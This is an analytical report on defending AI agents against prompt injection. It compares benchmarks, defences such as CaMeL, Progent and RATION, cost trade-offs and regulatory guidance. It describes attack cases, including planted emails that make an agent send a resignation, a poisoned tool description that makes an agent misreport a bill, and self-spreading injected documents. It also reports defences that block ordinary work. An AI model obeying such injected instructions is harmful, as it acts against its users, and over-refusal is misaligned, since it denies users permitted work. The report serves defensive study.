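AgentDojo's tasks are short, and the agent can plan nearly all of them in advance. ASB's are even shorter, usually a single step. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that an agent can't fully plan, because each requires it to follow a helpful instruction it finds along the way. For example, the agent reads on a shop's checkout page that the shop has emailed a one-time password, so it has to open the mailbox before it can pay. The average AgentDyn task takes about seven steps across three applications, compared with 3.5 steps across 1.4 applications for AgentDojo.

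*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest attacks. It uses copies of more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Salesforce. An attacking agent refined each attack for up to ten rounds against an agent running GPT-5.1. Software then checked whether the harm had happened, for instance whether a payment had gone through. Between 17.7% (GPT-5.5) and 55.7% (Gemini 3 Pro) of the indirect attacks succeeded against undefended agents.

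DTap's attackers can also rewrite tool descriptions and skills, which are instruction files an agent loads for particular jobs. Both kinds of attack worked better than injections in emails and web pages. A stranger who can only send Dana an email has fewer options, so DTap probably overstates the risk for a firm that controls its own tools.

### Thirteen defences compared

Du and colleagues used GPT-5.4 on DTap and the older GPT-4.1 on the other benchmarks. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, followed by benign utility.

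| Defence | What it does | DTap | AgentDyn | AgentDojo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 38.7% / 80.7% | 53.7% / 68.3% | 62.5% / 86.0% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 32.5% / 77.7% | 46.2% / 68.3% | 48.1% / 86.1% |
| PI Detector | Scans tool results for injections | 26.3% / 56.3% | 1.0% / 1.7% | 9.0% / 50.5% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses the tools before the agent reads anything | 11.2% / 29.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 3.4% / 34.5% |
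| Progent | Checks calls against rules written for the task | 31.1% / 77.1% | 2.2% / 6.7% | 7.1% / 80.9% |
| CaMeL | Keeps untrusted text away from the planning model | 28.4% / 68.7% | 0.2% / 0.0% | 0.2% / 42.5% |
| RATION | Limits single actions and running totals | 16.5% / 80.4% | 1.4% / 63.3% | 0.0% / 83.6% |

CaMeL's 0.2% attack success rate on AgentDyn has little value because the agent completed no tasks there. On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped almost every attack, and the agent completed about half as much work as it did without CaMeL. On DTap, the agent still completed most of its work, but CaMeL stopped only about a quarter of the attacks.

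Progent's effect on completed work depends heavily on the tasks. On ASB, it cut attack success from 46.8% to 0.7% with no loss of benign utility, but on AgentDyn it reduced completed work by nine-tenths. Given these results, a firm could reasonably choose Progent for an agent that does short, repetitive jobs but reject it for a general-purpose agent.

RATION's benign utility on AgentDyn was five points below the undefended agent's. With 60 tasks, that is a difference of three tasks, well within the margin of error.

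### Why the defences blocked ordinary work

Li and colleagues tested ten defences on AgentDyn and concluded that almost none was ready to deploy. CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the 12 models they tried, which supports Xiang and colleagues' argument that fixed plans fail when a task changes.

Other defences failed for different reasons. Tool Filter removed tools that looked irrelevant to the request but were needed in a later step. Progent had trouble assigning permissions among more than 30 tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked nearly everything useful. Two of the three detectors treated helpful instructions as injections.

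The third detector, Prompt Guard 2, had little effect on task completion unless there was an attack. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 60.0% of tasks when it was not attacked and 20.8% when it was. When the software found an injection, it discarded the whole tool result, including the information the task needed. This supports the approach in Claude Code, which adds a warning and lets the agent keep reading.

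The most practical defence in the test was Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. It completed 55.0% of tasks, and 9.0% of attacks against it succeeded.

These results may underestimate defences that can ask a person for help. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because otherwise many stopped and waited. In an office where Dana answers such questions, agents using CaMeL or Progent might complete more tasks, but they would interrupt her work.

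### How RATION limits an agent

RATION is meant to let the agent change its plan while limiting how much it can do. Suppose Dana asks her assistant to send Priya the delivery schedule in a single email.

1. Before the agent starts, a model reads Dana's request and extracts the limits she stated: the recipient is Priya, and there is one email.
2. The model assigns the request to a category, such as sending documents. Past runs in that category supply a list of permitted tools and three thresholds, covering total tool calls, calls that change data or contact someone, and tokens used. Each threshold is normally the 95th percentile of the past runs.
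3. Ordinary software checks every call and keeps running totals.
4. If a call breaks a stated limit or uses an unlisted tool, the software blocks it. If a call crosses a threshold, the software holds it and tells the agent to reread the request. The threshold then rises by half.

Dana states no limits when she asks for her morning summary. But if past summaries never involved sending mail, the send tool isn't on the list of allowed tools, so the stranger's instruction to forward the contract prices fails.

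Running totals also catch harm that builds up from permitted actions. Du and colleagues give the example of an injected log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. In a separate test with no attacker, 12 web tasks led to a missing page. The undefended agent acted unsafely in ten of them, usually by probing parts of the site that nobody had asked about, while the agent with RATION acted unsafely in none.

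The thresholds are weaker than the other rules because a hijacked agent can insist on an action until the threshold rises far enough. RATION also sets no limit on values the agent discovers while working. If Dana asked the assistant to send prices to the address in Marta's email, RATION would have no recipient to check against, so an attacker who had swapped the address could get the prices with an ordinary number of calls. CaMeL's label check would catch that theft.

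Du and colleagues added RATION's controls one at a time. The table gives attack success and then benign utility for DTap's telecom tasks and for AgentDyn.

| Controls in use | DTap telecom | AgentDyn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.3% / 75.5% | 53.7% / 68.3% |
| Stated limits on single calls | 17.2% / 71.8% | 22.4% / 65.0% |
| Plus stated limits on totals | 14.7% / 71.8% | 9.1% / 65.0% |
| Plus tool lists from past runs | 6.4% / 70.0% | 5.9% / 70.0% |
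| Plus thresholds from past runs | 6.4% / 72.7% | 1.4% / 63.3% |

The limits that users stated account for about 77% of the reduction in attack success on the telecom tasks and 85% on AgentDyn. The thresholds, the most original part of the design, stopped no further attacks on the telecom tasks. On AgentDyn they stopped some further attacks but lowered utility under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. A firm could therefore start by enforcing stated recipients, amounts and counts, which requires no history.

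The rest of RATION depends on good records of past runs. When Du and colleagues replaced these with runs of invented requests, security barely changed, but benign utility fell from 63.3% to 53.3% on AgentDyn and from 80.0% to 48.3% on ASB. A firm using its own logs should remove any hijacked runs, because RATION adds every tool used in a past run to the permitted list.

### Token costs

Defences that call a model repeatedly also raise the running cost. The table gives the tokens used, in millions.

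| Defence | DTap telecom | AgentDyn | AgentDojo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.63 | 1.89 | 0.93 |
| Sandwich | 1.69 | 1.97 | 1.63 |
| Tool Filter | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Progent | 4.29 | 1.90 | 2.83 |
| RATION | 2.17 | 2.47 | 1.42 |

RATION added 31% to 53% to the cost on these three benchmarks, since it calls a model only before the task starts. Progent roughly tripled the cost on AgentDojo. Tool Filter's cost looks low because its agents stopped early without finishing their tasks.

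Du and colleagues rank the defences by utility under attack minus attack success, divided by tokens. Tool Filter ranks first on AgentDojo by this measure, although its agent completed less than a quarter of the attacked tasks. The number of tokens used per completed task is more useful to a buyer. On AgentDyn, an agent with Progent used about as many tokens as an undefended agent but completed about a tenth as many ordinary tasks, so it used roughly ten times as many tokens per completed task.

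### Attacks adapted to RATION

Du and colleagues also attacked RATION using knowledge of how it works. In PAIR, one of the attacks, a model rewrote the injection after each failure. In another, a search program kept the best injections and varied them. Each attack had up to 200 runs per task. The researchers then replayed the resulting injections against the other defences.

| Attack on DTap's telecom tasks | None | Tool Filter | Progent | CaMeL | RATION | RATION with description check |
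| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original attacks | 42.3% | 9.0% | 30.5% | 36.4% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 64.5% | 24.1% | 51.2% | 47.0% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| Search | 42.2% | 14.5% | 30.7% | 38.0% | 15.7% | 1.2% |

All the PAIR and search attacks that beat RATION altered a tool's description. In one case, the attacker added a false billing rule to the description of the tool that looks up bills. The tool returned $75.89, but the agent told the user the bill was $80.00. Every call was permitted, and RATION doesn't check the agent's answer.

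The last column adds software that restores the trusted description of each tool before the agent sees it. Attack success stayed at 1.2% even after the researchers repeated the two searches against the improved system. They didn't repeat the searches against the other defences, so the last column isn't a fair comparison with them. The result still suggests that any firm using outside tools should keep approved copies of the tools' descriptions.

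### How far to trust the comparison

Du and colleagues were testing their own method against rivals, some of which they rebuilt themselves. CaMeL's results also come from different versions. Another team wrote the version tested on DTap, which only approximates CaMeL's data tracking, so the 28.4% result is weak evidence about the original design. On ASB, the researchers turned off the parts of CaMeL that need manual configuration.

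The drop in completed tasks on AgentDyn is better established. Using GPT-4o, Li and colleagues measured a benign utility of 8.3% for Tool Filter and 6.7% for Progent, close to what Du and colleagues found with GPT-4.1. The two teams' results for CaMeL also agree, but this is weaker evidence because both used the version supplied with the benchmark.

Replaying attacks made for RATION probably makes its rivals look stronger than they are, because an attacker who targeted Progent directly might do better against it. The choice of telecom tasks favours RATION, which let through 6.4% of the original attacks there but 35.3% on DTap's coding tasks and 39.4% on its medical ones. Nobody has published adaptive attacks against RATION in those two areas. RATION's tool lists and thresholds also came from other tasks in the same benchmark, which probably resemble the test tasks more than a firm's past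 requests resemble its future ones.

### A gate and a sandbox for commands

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, September 2026) studied agents that run commands on a computer. It assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and measured how many harmful commands still got through.

In Jing's design, the agent proposes a command and a separate gate checks it against fixed rules. Another program runs the command only if the gate has approved it, and an auditor reviews the records. Each approval works once and covers only the exact file that the gate checked, so the agent can't get approval for a harmless script and then swap in another. Finally, a sandbox restricts where the agent can write.

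| Controls | Disguised harmful commands permitted | Ordinary tasks refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full approval system | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full approval system and sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The gate and approval system removed about two-thirds of the risk without refusing any ordinary work. The sandbox then removed three-quarters of what remained, but it caused all six refusals among the 54 ordinary tasks. Jing traces these refusals to folders where the gate allowed work but the sandbox did not let the agent write. Aligning the two sets of permissions might let the agent complete some of the refused tasks.

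The 7.7% comes partly from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran the commands for real, 5 of the 66 that tested the sandbox (7.6%) took effect. But they weren't the five the model had predicted, and one deleted a file on another drive, outside the agent's workspace. One person also did the whole study on one Windows computer, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

The gate uses no tokens. Asking a commercial model to judge each command cost an average of $0.22, or $11,000 a year for 50,000 commands. The models were also poor judges. Claude Opus 5, told to require approval for anything dangerous, let through 53 of 59 disguised commands. However, Jing counted a request for approval as letting the command through, so the result would be better where a person reads the requests.

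One of Jing's four software defects made the gate refuse two kinds of valid request, because the program defaulted to refusal when it hit its own error. A firm that tests only with attacks could easily mistake a fault like this for good security.

### When the model already resists most attacks

Du and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 for AgentDyn and AgentDojo because the newer GPT-5.4 left too few successful attacks to compare defences. With no defence, none of the AgentDyn attacks and 0.2% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4. On AgentDyn with that model, CaMeL would have had no successful attacks to prevent, but would still have kept the agent from completing any tasks.

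But a firm can't conclude from one good benchmark result that its model needs no defence. Attacks on GPT-5.4 with no defence succeeded 43.2% of the time on ASB and 53.3% of the time on DTap's travel tasks. Li and colleagues themselves describe AgentDyn's attacks as relatively weak against the latest models.

Whether separation is worth its cost depends on the hijack rate and the value of the lost work. With the earlier numbers, each percentage point on the hijack rate costs Dana's firm $20,000 a year. Suppose the assistant's work is worth $40,000 a year, and CaMeL stops nearly all thefts but halves the work, as it did on AgentDojo. The firm loses $20,000 of work a year, so CaMeL saves money only if the hijack rate is above 1%, ignoring the cost of building it. It would be worth having at GPT-5.6 Sol's benchmark rate of 3.1% but not at Opus 5's 0.2%. An attacker who practised on the same assistant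 might raise Opus 5's rate above 1%.

The result changes if the assistant only writes summaries. A fixed plan might then prevent 2% of the work from being completed, at a cost of $800 a year, and CaMeL would save more than it costs at any hijack rate above 0.04%.

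## Complete protection or proportionate countermeasures

A firm that adopts CaMeL only if its hijack rate is above 1% has accepted that some attacks will succeed. Many security engineers dislike accepting that when the flaw is known, and would rather have complete protection or no agent at all. "Complete protection" can mean at least three things, some much more attainable than others.

| Meaning | Attainable now? | Price |
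| --- | --- | --- |
| No injection ever hijacks the agent | Only by keeping all untrusted text away from it | Every task that involves such text |
| A stated harm can't happen even after a hijack | Yes, for many harms | Blocked tasks, and rules that someone has to keep correct |
| No loss ever occurs | No | No amount of spending achieves it |

Even if Dana's assistant read only messages from colleagues, an attacker who broke into a colleague's account could still plant an injection.

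A guaranteed limit on harm is more realistic. If the firm closes every route by which the assistant can send data out, a hijacked assistant can't give Dana's prices to a stranger. CaMeL offers a similar guarantee while letting the assistant keep the send tool. But either guarantee covers only the harms the firm named in advance.

Losses would continue even if no agent ever obeyed an injection. Willison, in *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, recounts how people took over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to link those accounts to a new email address. They didn't need to hide any text, because Meta had given the assistant the power to change the link. Willison also accepts a commenter's point that the model never followed a planted instruction in Johann Rehberger's attack on Claude Code's auto mode. The harmful code ran because of a file the agent had downloaded,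 so a model that ignored every injection might have run it too.

### Why SQL injection has a cure

David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes the best-known official argument against expecting a complete fix for prompt injection. It starts by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection.

SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. A badly written shop website might build a command by pasting whatever a visitor types as their name into "find the orders of this customer". A visitor who adds some SQL after the name can change the command and read everyone's orders. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a gap where the name goes and supplies the name separately. The command is already fixed before the name is filled in, so the database treats the name only as a value to look up.

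Many sites were slow to adopt the fix. David C dates the peak of these attacks to around 2010, and The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims in that decade. Better defaults have since made the flaw rare in websites. David C fears a similar wave of breaches if firms build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection.

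His argument that prompt injection is harder to cure has four steps:

1. The cures for SQL injection and similar flaws enforce a difference between instructions and data that the underlying system already recognises.
2. A language model recognises no such difference.
3. Detectors, training and labels try to add the difference to a technology that lacks it, so they make attacks less likely without ruling them out.
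4. Injection is therefore a residual risk, which a firm has to manage through design and operation because no product can remove it.

David C concludes that a system that can't tolerate that risk may be a poor use of a language model. To judge whether a system can tolerate it, a firm should imagine an attacker with direct access to every tool the model can call. With Dana's original assistant, the attacker could search, delete and send her mail.

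### Whether injection can be solved

David C's claim about how models work is well supported. Willison summarises research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models judge where text comes from more by its style than by the labels around it. When the researchers reworded attacks to look less like a model's own reasoning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, although both versions would mean the same thing to a person.

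Injections need not keep succeeding. Training can make a behaviour very reliable without any built-in mechanism to enforce it, and the results of 2026 suggest that this is happening. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Willison also describes a public challenge, run by Fernando Irarrázaval, in which about 2,000 people emailed an agent to try to get a secret out of it. The agent ran on the older Claude Opus 4.6, with a short list of written rules against revealing credentials or obeying commands in emails. After 6,000 attempts, nobody had succeeded.

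A run of failed attacks can put an upper limit on the success rate, but it can't show that the rate is zero. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so 6,000 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.05%. This limit applies only to attackers like the ones who took part. Willison was impressed by the result, but still wouldn't deploy an agent if an injection could make it cause irreversible damage.

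In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls preventing prompt injection "impossible in the general case" but says that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. One reader objected that the paper Schneier cited is about jailbreaks and doesn't prove that prevention is impossible, and that a different kind of model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection seems right. Nobody has shown that every possible model must be vulnerable, and David C says only that there is "a good chance" of never having a proper cure.

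The NCSC's practical advice still holds despite this weakness, because a firm deploying an agent today has to use today's models. But the residual risk is now smaller. A use that was unacceptable at a 30% hijack rate may well be acceptable at 0.2%, so firms should reconsider some of the uses they rejected in 2025.

The SQL comparison also makes the cure for SQL injection seem broader than it is. A parameterised query guarantees that a visitor's text can't change the command, but the visitor can still give a false name or order goods with a stolen card. Similarly, a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could still treat a fake invoice as genuine. The closest equivalent of a parameterised query is therefore a system like CaMeL, which determines the program before any part of the system reads the email. David C cites CaMeL as one of the first major publications on mitigating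 injection through design, so his pessimism about models doesn't extend to limits imposed outside them.

### The case for demanding guarantees

Willison has been the most persistent critic of nearly perfect defences. In *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022), he called a security measure that works 99% of the time "no good" against attackers who look for the cases it misses. His example was an injection that also told the detector to report that nothing was wrong. He added that a filter strict enough to catch everything would also stop users from translating an article about prompt injection.

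Willison (2025) argues that parameterised queries give complete protection when developers apply them correctly, in reply to the common objection that no security measure is perfect. If a developer forgot to use one somewhere, adding it restores full protection. A filter can't be repaired this way, because even after it blocks a reported attack, an attacker can reword that attack in endless ways, and nobody knows how many of those versions still work.

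An article in *The Economist* recommended building AI systems the way Victorian engineers built bridges, much stronger than necessary because they couldn't trust the quality of their iron. Willison (2025), discussing the article in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, agrees that software built on language models needs tolerances and redundancy, but doesn't think these are enough for security. An attacker looks for a system's weakest point and targets it, whereas a bridge's weakest girder is overloaded only by chance.

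This matters most when many firms use the same agent. Suppose 1,000 firms run identical copies of a mail assistant, and a new injection has a 0.2% chance of working on it. An attacker who sends a different untested injection to each firm can expect two hijacks. But the attacker could subscribe to the product and test 500 injections in private. If the tests are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one works. The attacker can then send a working injection to all 1,000 firms. A model's responses vary from run to run, so the injection wouldn't hijack every copy, but it might hijack hundreds. In practice the tests wouldn't be independent, and the attacker might need far more of them or never find an injection that works.

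An injection can also spread without further effort from the attacker. Willison describes a demonstration by Håkon Måløy in which hidden instructions in a Word document made Microsoft's Copilot copy them into the next document it helped write, which could then infect others. Microsoft had 144 days' notice before publication, but Willison reports that no available mitigation covered the whole class of attack. The five-number formula would understate the loss from such an attack because it counts each hijack separately.

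Even if attackers don't practice and injections don't spread, a low hijack rate produces many hijacks at scale. If a provider's assistants read one injection in each of a million mailboxes, a 0.2% hijack rate produces 2,000 hijacks. At the same rate, Dana's firm, with 20 injections a year, would expect one hijack in 25 years. Anthropic accepted a version of this point when it released Claude Opus 4.5. With safeguards on, an adaptive attacker had succeeded in 1.4% of attempts in the browser, and Anthropic wrote that even 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

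Firms may also misread a long period without incidents. Willison quotes Rehberger's warning that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". They then drop precautions because nothing went wrong last time. A guaranteed limit is less vulnerable to this mistake because it doesn't depend on anyone staying alert, although someone could still remove it.

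### The case for proportion

A firm with a limited budget can't buy a guarantee against every harm. At Opus 5's benchmark rate of 0.2%, the expected loss from email at Dana's firm is $4,000 a year. Spending $50,000 a year to remove that loss would leave the firm $46,000 worse off, and less able to deal with ordinary phishing or stolen laptops. Staff time is limited too, and somebody has to write and maintain the rules behind each guarantee.

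Guarantees also reduce how much work agents complete, as CaMeL's failure to finish any AgentDyn task showed. The Record reports that the proposer of one strict design, which David C's article repeats, acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". A firm that does without the agent still needs the work done, usually by people who read the same emails and are sometimes deceived by them.

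OpenAI's Atlas is a web browser whose agent can click and type in the user's accounts. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI says that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees difficult. OpenAI aims to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive, until people can trust the agent as they would a competent and security-aware colleague.

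OpenAI illustrates the problem with an attack that its automated attacker found. A planted email contained instructions for the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later requested an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. According to The Decoder, the updated agent detected the injection and prompted the user for instructions.

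The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as trust and time pressure, and employers can train staff to resist them, but prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that only the developer can fix. The comparison therefore shifts responsibility to users or suggests that the flaw is acceptable because people get fooled too.

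The objection is right about responsibility. OpenAI advises users to stay logged out where possible, give narrow instructions and check confirmation requests carefully. These are sensible precautions, but the paid testers' 13.6% catch rate suggests that checking confirmation requests won't achieve much. A customer also can't retrain a rented model after it makes a mistake, the way an employer can retrain an accounts clerk.

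But the cause of an error doesn't determine whether a firm can tolerate it. A cap on refunds limits the loss whether the agent fails through a technical flaw or bad judgement. The Decoder based its doubts about using agents for banking partly on Opus 4.5, against which it said targeted attacks succeeded more than three times in ten. With newer models, that figure is a much weaker reason to reject such uses altogether.

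The comparison with people is most misleading about how failures combine. Copies of an agent share the same weaknesses, whereas a lie that fools one accounts clerk may not fool the next. A fooled agent can also search six years of mail in a few seconds, which a clerk can't. Copies share repairs too, as the Atlas update shows, while an employer has to train each clerk separately. OpenAI's automated attacker has another advantage over outsiders because it has access to the target model's private reasoning. Whether this keeps OpenAI ahead of attackers depends on how often it finds a weakness first, and it publishes no figures on that.

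### When a low rate is enough

Willison and the advocates of proportionate countermeasures disagree less than their slogans suggest. In 2022 he accepted that defences that work 95% of the time might be good enough for some applications, but said that other systems perhaps shouldn't exist until there is a robust solution. David C says something similar about systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk. The practical question is which systems can rely on imperfect defences.

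A firm can start by calculating the highest hijack rate it could accept:

tolerable hijack rate = yearly loss the firm will accept ÷ (attempts per year × chance of reaching something valuable × chance that the harm completes × loss)

Suppose Dana's firm will accept an expected loss of $5,000 a year. With the earlier numbers, the denominator is 20 × 0.5 × 0.4 × $500,000, or $2 million, so the tolerable rate is 0.25%. About 1,200 failed attacks in a row would be reasonable evidence that the agent stays within that rate, provided the attacks resemble the real ones.

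The tolerable rate is very sensitive to the circumstances. If the firm could recover 90% of each loss, for example by recalling a payment, the rate would rise to 2.5%. If a theft cost $50 million, it would fall to 0.0025%, or one in 40,000. It would also fall to 0.0025% if the loss stayed at $500,000 but a public support address attracted 2,000 injections a year.

The firm would need about 120,000 failed attacks to support a rate of one in 40,000. Automated testing has made that affordable, but the result would describe only the attacks the testing software could generate. At rates that low, the firm learns more from checking whether a rule blocks the harm than from running more tests. An average is also the wrong measure for a loss that would bankrupt the firm, because the firm wouldn't survive to benefit from the good years.

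| Agent | Worst single loss | Strangers' text | Identical copies elsewhere | What is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorts newsletters into folders | Small and reversible | Constant | Many | A low hijack rate |
| Answers staff questions from internal manuals | Moderate | Rare | Few | A low hijack rate and narrow permissions |
| Summarises a sales manager's mail | Large and irreversible if prices leak | Constant | Many | A guarantee that prices can't leave, and a low rate of false summaries |
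| Pays invoices that arrive by email | Large and hard to reverse | In every invoice | Few | A guarantee on recipients and amounts |

In the third row, the firm needs a guarantee only against theft. A false summary might mislead Dana, but she can usually discover and correct it, so the firm can tolerate a low rate of such errors. If the firm asked whether the whole agent is completely protected, it would either reject a useful assistant or leave open a route for theft that it could have closed.

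The number of copies affects a vendor more directly than it does the vendor's customers. Dana's firm bears only its own loss, while the vendor's product could cause losses at every firm that uses it. The vendor can therefore justify spending far more on a guarantee than any single customer could, and can spread the cost among all its customers.

### What European law requires

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) (GDPR) requires proportionate protection. Under Article 32, organisations that handle personal data must ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk", taking into account the state of the art, the costs of implementation, the nature and purposes of the processing, and how likely and severe the harm is. The duty covers accidental as well as unlawful disclosure, so it applies when an assistant mixes up two customers' data and when it obeys an attacker.

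Article 32 of the GDPR refers to risks to people's rights and freedoms, while the formula used for Dana's firm counts only the firm's own loss. If the mailbox contained customers' medical details, a theft might cost the firm little but harm those customers a great deal, so the $5,000 that the firm is willing to lose wouldn't determine whether its security was appropriate. Article 32 wouldn't apply to a price list with no personal data.

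Because the standard refers to the state of the art, it can also rise. Regulators may come to expect a precaution that was unusual in 2025, such as checking every address an agent loads, once it is cheap and common.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency that led to the publication of personal data about millions of people in 2019. It held that judges can't infer from a breach alone that an organisation's security was inappropriate, but that the organisation has to prove it was appropriate. According to the Court's press release on the judgment, *Cybercrime* (2023), even the fear that someone might misuse the data can count as damage. Porcedda (2024) discusses the case in *The GDPR as a cyber risk management system* as an example of the GDPR's risk-based approach. The ruling gives a firm with an AI agent a reason to record which risks it considered and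 why it accepted those that remain.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires designers of high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The systems must resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities, with technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but it does cover inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. It requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to these attacks "where appropriate". The inclusion of detection and response suggests that prevention isn't expected to work every time.

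These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that Annex III of the Act classifies as high-risk. For high-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), explains that Annex III covers specified uses in areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants would probably qualify, but Dana's mail assistant probably wouldn't.

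Systems on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. In 2028, a private employer could therefore still be using an applicant-screening agent that Article 15 doesn't cover, although the GDPR's security duty already applies to the personal data in every CV the agent reads.

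## The recommended balance and a worked budget

European law requires a firm to match its security to the risk but doesn't specify which measures should come first. Security agencies and technology companies give more practical advice, and most prioritize limiting what an agent can do over filtering what it reads.

### What the guidance puts first

David C's article for the NCSC lists four kinds of control, in this order:

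1. Awareness. Developers, security teams and the people who own the risk should know that injection exists and that no product removes it.
2. Secure design. Deterministic rules outside the model limit what the system can do.
3. Making injection harder, for example by marking outside text as data.
4. Monitoring. The firm logs enough to notice an attack, including failed tool calls, and responds.

David C says design should focus more on deterministic limits than on keeping malicious text away from the model, though he doesn't formally rank the four. He also warns against filters that block known phrases and against any product whose seller claims it can "stop" injection.

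His list follows TS 104 223, a standard for all kinds of AI systems. ETSI (2025), the European telecommunications standards body, published it in April 2025 with 13 principles and 72 provisions. The current version, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), became a full European standard, EN 304 223, that December. It mentions indirect prompt injection only in its introduction, so a firm could work through the whole standard without testing for that attack.

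The most direct official advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the NCSC and four other agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand. Microsoft wrote *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) for its own customers, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, wrote *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense* for its own.

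| Guidance | What it puts first | Role of filters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| David C, for the NCSC | Deterministic limits on actions | A later step that lowers the chance of a hijack |
| ETSI | Staff awareness, then secure design | One requirement among many |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | No broad or unrestricted access | One part of a layered defence |
| Microsoft | A separate identity and a narrow role for each agent | No substitute for hard limits on access |
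| AWS, on injection | A check on every input | The main defence |

All of them except AWS's page on injection start with people or permissions. The six agencies illustrate why with an invented procurement agent that has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for narrow permissions, since attacks are hardest to spot when the agent is allowed to do almost anything.

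### The American guidance and OWASP's lists

In January 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, asked for comments on agent security in *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. Many commenters wanted the government to explain how to implement these principles.

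The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum and the security companies Elastic and CrowdStrike all argued for at least one deterministic security layer outside the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google and Microsoft helped found, also advises deployers to rely on established controls such as sandboxes and least privilege. This advice suits a firm that rents its model, because the firm can change the agent's permissions but not the model's training.

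The centre has since been renamed. According to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026), the federal government now says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Under its new name, the centre contributed to *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. The first technical control in that document is least privilege. It also recommends a strict list of allowed network destinations where possible, a monitored gateway for all the network access an agent needs, and a way to shut agents down quickly.

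These practices are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, though the agencies say they may also apply to deployers. They cover agents that exceed their instructions without any attacker involved. The agencies treat an injected command as an instruction, so their definition of an incident excludes hijacks. They still recommend much the same controls as the NCSC. This is another reason for funding those controls, since they also contain an agent's own mistakes.

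Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection as the top security risk for generative AI. Okta's *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* points out that OWASP's ten main risks for language-model applications also include "Excessive Agency", which means giving an AI system more power to act than its job needs. These lists rank risks rather than defences, so injection's top rank does not necessarily mean that injection defences should get the most money. The best response may be to narrow the agent's permissions.

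### Where the advice differs

AWS tells customers to check every input to the agent, including web pages, tool outputs, memory and messages from other agents. It recommends blocking text even when the detector reports only low confidence of an injection. This emphasis on inputs partly reflects how AWS divides its documentation, which covers tool parameters and memory on separate pages, and AWS also sells the detector it recommends.

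AWS warns that vague rules about forbidden topics produce false alarms, which lead teams to weaken their guardrails or turn them off. An injection detector that blocks on weak evidence could easily have the same effect.

Red Hat compares guardrails to web application firewalls, which catch known attacks on applications that nobody has properly secured. It adds that guardrails have to be fast, so they usually run on a smaller model than the agent does. They may therefore miss an injection hidden in a puzzle that the agent can solve. A guardrail as capable as the agent would avoid this, but every request would take longer and use more tokens.

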